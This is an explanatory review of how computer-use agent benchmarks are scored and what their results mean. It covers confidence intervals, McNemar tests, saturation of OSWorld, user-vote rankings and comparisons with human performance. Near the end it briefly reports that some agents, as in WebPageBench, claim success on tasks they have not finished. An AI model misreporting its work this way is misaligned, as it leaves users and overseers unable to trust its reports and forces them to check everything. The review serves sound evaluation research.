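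Even plain repetition can be impractical. *PersonaTrail* (2026) tests personalised web agents on live sites, with up to 2,524 requests for each combination of model and method. Three rounds of the full experiment would have taken millions of browser steps, so only the tests of two models were repeated. The standard deviation between rounds was at most 1.4 points, which suggests that chance variation between runs is small. However, every round used the same requests, and a different sample could have produced a quite different score.

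*cua-speedrun* (2026) cites Sahu and Pandey's finding that claims based on single runs are unreliable because results vary between runs and between samples of tasks. It also lists methods for predicting a full score from a small subset of tasks. These methods save money, but a small, fixed subset would be even easier to memorise than the full benchmark.

### Three successes in three runs

An agent that succeeds in all three of its runs at a task has an observed success rate of 100%, but three runs can't show that it never fails. The usual formula for a margin of error, the Wald interval, depends on √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*R*), where p̂ is the observed success rate and *R* is the number of runs. If p̂ is 1, the result is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem:

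centre = (p̂ + *z*²/2*R*) / (1 + *z*²/*R*)

half-width = *z* / (1 + *z*²/*R*) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*R* + *z*²/4*R*²)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Three successes in three runs give a centre of 0.72 and a half-width of 0.28, so the interval runs from about 44% to 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 44% would succeed in all three runs about one time in 12, so the result does not rule out such an agent.

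A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of experiments. In simulations based on DigiWorld results with three runs per starting state, the Wald interval contained it only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time. The Wald interval performed badly because the three runs from almost every starting state either all succeeded or all failed.

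### From single tasks to a whole benchmark

The simplest way to calculate a benchmark's margin of error assumes that the result of each task is independent of the others. But tasks in the same app share screens and controls. An agent that can't use the calendar in a travel app, for example, will probably fail to book a flight, change a booking and compare fares for two dates.

Suppose a benchmark has ten apps with ten tasks each, and an agent succeeds on half of the 100 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way. If all ten tasks in an app always succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would in effect have only ten observations, and the margin would be about 31 points. Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these two cases.

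Repeated runs of one scenario have even more in common, which D'Oro and colleagues allow for with a hierarchical bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws a new set of results at random from the actual results, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates that set's score and repeats the process, here 1,000 times. The middle 95% of these scores forms the interval.

Within each app, the hierarchical version first draws scenarios, then starting states for each scenario, then runs for each starting state. For a payment app, one draw might pick the money-sending scenario twice and leave out the balance-checking one. The final score is the average of the apps' averages, so the largest shop, with 58 scenarios, counts the same as the music app, with 14.

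The team tested the method on simulated results with a known true score. The simulation had 15 apps with eight scenarios each, 27 starting states per scenario and three runs per starting state.

| What the bootstrap draws again | 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and starting states | 56% |
| Runs, starting states and scenarios | 95% |

Resampling only the runs gives a very narrow confidence interval because the simulation had 9,720 of them. But those runs covered only 120 scenarios, which differed greatly in difficulty. Based on the DigiWorld results, the team set the standard deviation at 25 points between scenarios in the same app and five points between starting states. Testers with a fixed budget would therefore usually learn more by adding new scenarios than by repeating the old ones.

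The five-point figure also helps in interpreting another of the team's results, in which changing only the theme moved Claude Opus 4.6's success rate by an average of 16 points, up or down. Random variation also produces such differences when there are few runs, so the real effect of the theme is probably much smaller.

The simulation has the structure the method assumes, so it shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. In a milder simulation, the full method's intervals contained the true score every time, which means they were wider than necessary. The method also does not resample the apps, so an interval for DigiWorld covers other scenarios and starting states in the same 15 apps but does not cover an agent's performance in other apps.

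On the real DigiWorld results, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped broadly, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. On three individual apps, the Wald intervals showed a winner between Claude and Gemini where the bootstrap intervals did not. The team estimates that a buyer who relied on those three results would risk choosing the worse model. But a buyer who needs one of the two must still choose, so the wider bootstrap interval helps only if it leads to more testing or to a decision on other grounds, such as price.

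### Leading models too close to separate

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a crude way to compare them when they attempted the same tasks. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that exactly one of the two models completed. In each of the benchmark's 600 tasks, other agents give conflicting reports, and the agent being tested has to find out which is true and act on it. It types commands and inspects screenshots but doesn't click, so the results are more useful here as an example of the statistics than as evidence about web skills.

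With a limit of 40 steps, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 29.2% of the tasks and the older Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 27.2%. The newer model completed 40 tasks that the older one failed, and the older one completed 28 that the newer one failed. If the models were equally good, each of these 68 tasks would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that the newer model is better. At the same rates, the benchmark would need roughly 1,100 tasks for the lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

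Comparing many models also increases the risk of finding false differences. Lai, Zhong and colleagues compared ten models with a limit of 20 steps, which makes 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a 5% threshold would still produce about two false differences on average. The team therefore divided the threshold by 45, to about 0.11%, and found significant differences in 21 pairs. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 25.2%, but its lead over six other models was not significant. The lowest of those six, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 19.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 28.7% in a separate run with 40 steps. Its lead over Opus 5 was not significant either, and the extra steps may account for part of it.

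The seven leading models are not necessarily equal. GPT-5.6 Sol, with 24.5%, was significantly better than GPT-5.6 Terra, with 20.0%. Claude Opus 5 had a larger lead over Terra, but the difference narrowly missed the significance threshold, at 0.15%. Sol and Terra come from the same company and may succeed on more of the same tasks. Their results would then differ on fewer tasks, which would make a smaller gap easier to detect.

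Even these tests may overstate statistical significance, because McNemar's test treats all 600 tasks as independent. The tasks come from only 20 basic scenarios, and each group of ten shares a workspace. The published 95% interval for Claude Opus 5, from 21.8% to 28.7%, should allow for this, because Lai and colleagues report calculating it by resampling the scenarios. Yet it is almost exactly the interval that 600 independent tasks would give. Either tasks from the same scenario are hardly more alike than tasks from different ones, or the interval is too narrow.

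## What scores say about use outside the benchmark

A benchmark's success rate can be precise and still poorly predict how an agent will do at someone's actual work. Predictive validity is the degree to which scores predict a result outside the test, such as how often an agent completes the tasks its users give it. This validity depends on the use, so scores on desktop tasks might predict how well agents edit spreadsheets but not how well they book flights.

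Researchers could test a benchmark's predictive validity in two ways. They could check whether users who try a set of agents rank them in the same order as the benchmark does. They could also check whether a new version of an agent that scores higher completes more of its users' tasks than the old version did.

Low benchmark scores can predict which agent will serve users best more reliably than high scores. Suppose three agents score 20%, 30% and 40% on a benchmark and complete 50%, 60% and 70% of their users' tasks. Each score is 30 points below the agent's completion rate, but a buyer who picks the top scorer still gets the best agent. If the same agents scored 94%, 95% and 96% on an easier benchmark, the scores would be higher but predict less, because chance could put the agents in almost any order. A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the maximum that it can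 no longer separate them.

### Where scores stand

OSWorld-Verified is close to saturation. In July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% with a 100-step limit, according to Yutori. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% with the same limit, and the highest score on the full leaderboard was 90.2%. Reviews of the benchmark suggest that 10% to 12% of its tasks have serious faults. Some of these faults let failed runs pass, so the share of faulty tasks doesn't set an exact ceiling on scores. Still, a lead of a few points at this level may have little to do with ability.

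Agents have more room to improve on OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer workflows. Its results are easy to misread because some reports count only complete successes and others give the partial score. The table shows results collected by Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, along with the conditions of each run.

| System | Complete success | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by the benchmark's makers in June 2026 |
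| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Simular's agent Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Run by Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Run by Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Run by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not reported | 69.2% | Best of three runs by Google, offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not reported | 72.6% | Run by OpenAI, offline tasks only |

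The text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 72.6% as a score, and only a label in the results table identifies it as partial. Sai had almost the same partial score but completed only 28.3% of the tasks. A reader could easily mistake Astra's partial score for a success rate and conclude that the model had reached human level, since people achieved a success rate of about 72% on the original OSWorld.

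Differences in conditions also make the rows hard to compare. Restricting the test to tasks that work offline seems to matter little for Claude Opus 5, whose partial score was 70.6% on the full set and 70.2% on the offline tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's partial score was about three points higher on the offline tasks than on the full set. Anthropic also changed the tasks and grading, with unknown effect. Steel.dev names Muse Spark's 32.0% as the best complete success rate it has tracked, evidently setting Fable 5.1 aside, while the top entry on Snorkel AI's own leaderboard is 44.3%. Complete success rates have risen quickly since June, but the best systems still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished.

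In late November 2026, Steel.dev had no OSWorld 2.0 results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

How well these scores predict an agent's usefulness also depends on how long its users would let it work. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost equal partial scores with a 500-step limit (49.5% and 49.1%). With a 150-step limit, GPT-5.5 scores 46.7% and Opus 20.3%. Part of this gap comes from how the benchmark counts steps, because GPT-5.5 could take several actions per step in these runs while Opus took one.

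### Whether users rank agents the same way

For *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had users compare agents. Each user chose a Windows or Ubuntu machine in the cloud, opened apps or uploaded files, and wrote a task. Two agents attempted it at the same time on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both without knowing which agent was which, marked each run as correct, partly correct or wrong, and voted for one agent or a tie. After filtering, the team had 2,201 votes from 1,058 users, covering 12 agents.

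The team converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If agents A and B have ratings *E*<sub>A</sub> and *E*<sub>B</sub>, and a tie counts as half a win, then:

A's expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>B</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rating, 1167, and OpenAI's Operator had 1064, so Claude should win about 64% of their contests.

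Five of the agents also had OSWorld scores in the team's comparison, and four of those five also had scores on two live-web benchmarks. The table gives their ranks within these small groups.

| Agent | Users' votes | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Runs that users marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 52.3% |
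| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 37.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 35.8% |

OSWorld's ranking of these five agents is fairly close to the users' ranking, although Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals relative to static benchmarks". The only difference is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 would mean identical orders. However, one of the paper's charts puts Operator ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 in the users' ranking, which contradicts the paper's leaderboard. With the chart's order, UI-TARS-1.5 drops from second on OSWorld to fourth among users, and the correlation falls to 0.7. With five agents, a random order would give a correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time and at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

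The live-web benchmarks matched users' preferences less closely. Of the four agents with scores on them, users preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it came third on both benchmarks. Operator came first on WebVoyager, but users ranked it third.

The clearest reversal involves CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click. With a limit of 50 steps, it scored 56.4% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. With the same limit in the Arena, users marked 41.8% of CoAct-1's runs as correct, compared with 52.0% of Claude's. CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its ten-point deficit could be due to chance, but a deficit that large would be unlikely if CoAct-1 truly led by 12 points.

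Wang and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences. One is that users brought different tasks from those in OSWorld. GPT-4o-mini classified only 20.7% of a sample of 1,000 user tasks as similar to OSWorld's, and UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on those than on the rest. About 42% of users' requests were for information and 31% were for new content, such as slides. The requests averaged about 17 words and often left out details that the agent needed.

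CoAct-1 often used code for tasks better done by clicking, and the recordings did not show its coding errors. The recordings may also have left out work that its scripts did correctly, which could partly explain why voters rated it low.

Users cared most about whether an agent completed the task, but they also cared about how it worked. Speed hardly mattered when both agents were correct. Users sometimes preferred an agent that failed after making clear progress or trying to correct its mistakes. Agents won comparisons most often when they asked the user one or two questions, and less often when they asked none or many. This doesn't prove that asking helps, because agents that know when to ask, such as Claude Sonnet 4, may also be better at the tasks.

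### The limits of user votes

These votes are an imperfect standard for judging a benchmark. About a third were ties, and three of the agents had only about 110 votes each. When three people separately labelled the same 100 runs, their agreement on preferences was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can also miss errors, as the outside annotators did when they first reviewed runs for the Universal Verifier.

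Most of the users (821 of 1,058) were paid participants. The team asked them for tasks they cared about, but they worked on borrowed machines without their own files or accounts unless they uploaded something. Filtering also removed tasks that needed an account or a payment, so the ranking doesn't show which agent users would prefer for a task like booking a hotel.

The 50-step limit may also have disadvantaged agents that are good at long tasks. When the team cut 100 pairs of runs to 15 steps and collected new votes, the resulting ranking correlated only 0.71 with the original.

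The users voted right after watching the recordings. Someone who relies on an agent at work might discover a wrong formula a week later and change their mind about the agent. A company could get better evidence from its own records by counting how often employees accept, correct or redo an agent's work over several months. It could then check whether benchmark scores had predicted those counts.

### Training on generated sites

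Evidence that gains carry over from one setting to another comes mainly from training. *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates practice websites from a short description, such as "online bookstore website", and a picture of a real page for style. Language models write tasks for the site, build the pages and data that those tasks require, and test and repair the code. They also write a checker that gives partial credit for each task. A site costs about $1.93 to generate.

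The team trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, on 600 of these tasks and tested it on three existing benchmarks. For comparison, they gave the same model the same amount of training on sites that the coding tool Claude Code had built.

| Training | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.0% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
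| Claude Code's sites | 23.7% | 25.2% | 5.1% |
| InfiniteWeb's sites | 28.7% | 31.4% | 10.3% |

The results are averages of three runs. On the live and desktop benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs was about one point, so the gains from InfiniteWeb's sites are unlikely to be due to chance. The weak results from Claude Code's sites show that practice on generated pages doesn't automatically help.

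To find out what the model had learned, Zhang and colleagues examined desktop tasks that it failed in every run before training and completed in every run afterwards. When asked to install Spotify, the untrained model searched the software store and stopped at the results, while the trained model installed it. In another task, the untrained model attached a file to an email, then kept reopening the file picker until it ran out of steps. The trained model saved the email and finished. Training had taught the model to keep trying, complete tasks and avoid repeating actions, which is useful in almost any program.

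This result shows that InfiniteWeb's sites can teach a model something useful, but it is only indirect evidence that scores on those sites would rank agents correctly. Practising scales makes people better pianists, but a contest in playing scales might not find the best performer. A test can also predict ability well without being useful for training. A direct check would score many agents on both the generated sites and live ones, then compare the rankings.

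The experiment provides some evidence that improvement on OSWorld predicts improvement on live sites. With 200, 400 and 600 training tasks, the model's OSWorld score rose to 27.3%, 29.7% and 31.4%, while its score on live sites rose to 25.3%, 27.3% and 28.7%. But this was one small model learning general habits. If developers instead trained a model on tasks very similar to OSWorld's, its OSWorld score might rise with little benefit elsewhere. Even in this experiment, about half of the extra successes on live sites were on easy tasks, and the success rate on hard tasks rose only from 5.3% to 9.2%.

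### Whether scores above the human level mean computer use is solved

Claude Fable 5's 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified is well above the 72% for people in the original study. The conclusion that computer use is therefore solved depends on four premises:

1. Agents complete more of the benchmark's tasks than the people in the comparison did.
2. Those people represent competent computer users.
3. The tasks represent what people do with computers.
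4. Agents also match people in time, cost and consistency, or these don't matter.

The evidence for the first premise is good. People would probably do better on the repaired tasks than on the originals, but their success rate would have to rise by 14 points to match Fable 5's. A 14-point lead on about 360 tasks is also too large to be due to chance.

The premise about competent users is much weaker. The participants in the original study were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. Their 72% is a fair estimate of how well capable newcomers do. An accountant who uses spreadsheets every day would probably do better on the spreadsheet tasks, and someone who knew a program's conventions might also have less trouble with vague instructions. In StressWeb, where the tasks were clearer and the sites simpler, graduate students passed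 every checkpoint. The "human level" therefore depends on the people and the test, and OSWorld has no published figure for experts.

Results on other tests make it hard to argue that agents have only learned OSWorld's tasks. The best evidence comes from live websites. In Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Fable 5 scored 80% on 100 tasks that included filling in forms, handling downloaded files and combining information from several sites. Browser Use makes the software that ran the agent, so it has an interest in a high score. Models have also become better at finding controls on crowded professional screens. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests only that skill, OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

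OSWorld 2.0 is the strongest evidence against the claim that computer use is solved. Most of the original OSWorld's tasks are small, while 69.6% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks take a skilled person more than an hour, according to Snorkel AI (2026), which supported the benchmark with a grant. Agents' rates of complete success are low, but people might also miss some checkpoints. The annotators' completed runs show that people can do every task, but not how often they would succeed on the first attempt. Even if people also make mistakes, users have little reason to consider computer use solved when agents leave tasks such as expense claims incomplete.

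Agents are now faster than people in some comparisons. In OpenAI's simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. The median for a skilled person was about 96 minutes. But Astra's time includes tasks it didn't finish, and someone would still have to find and fix the errors.

Unfinished tasks affect cost in the same way. Sai cost $15.70 per attempted task and completed 28.3% of them, so each completed task cost about $56. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $48 for a task of median length. The two costs are close, but the agent's excludes checking which tasks it completed. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 cost about $196 per completed task in June. Prices are also falling. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. Agents may already be cheaper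 than people on short web tasks. Fable 5's BU Bench run cost $581 for 80 successes, or about $7.30 each.

Consistency is harder to compare because the 72% for people doesn't show how often someone who completes a task once would complete it again. When agents repeated OSWorld tasks, they often failed ones they had completed before, and Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a single run. It also matters whether an agent reports its failures. A person who can't finish a form will usually tell whoever asked for it, while some agents, like those in WebPageBench, report success on tasks they haven't finished. An employer could plan around an agent that fails 14% of the time if it reported its failures, but otherwise someone would have to check all its work.
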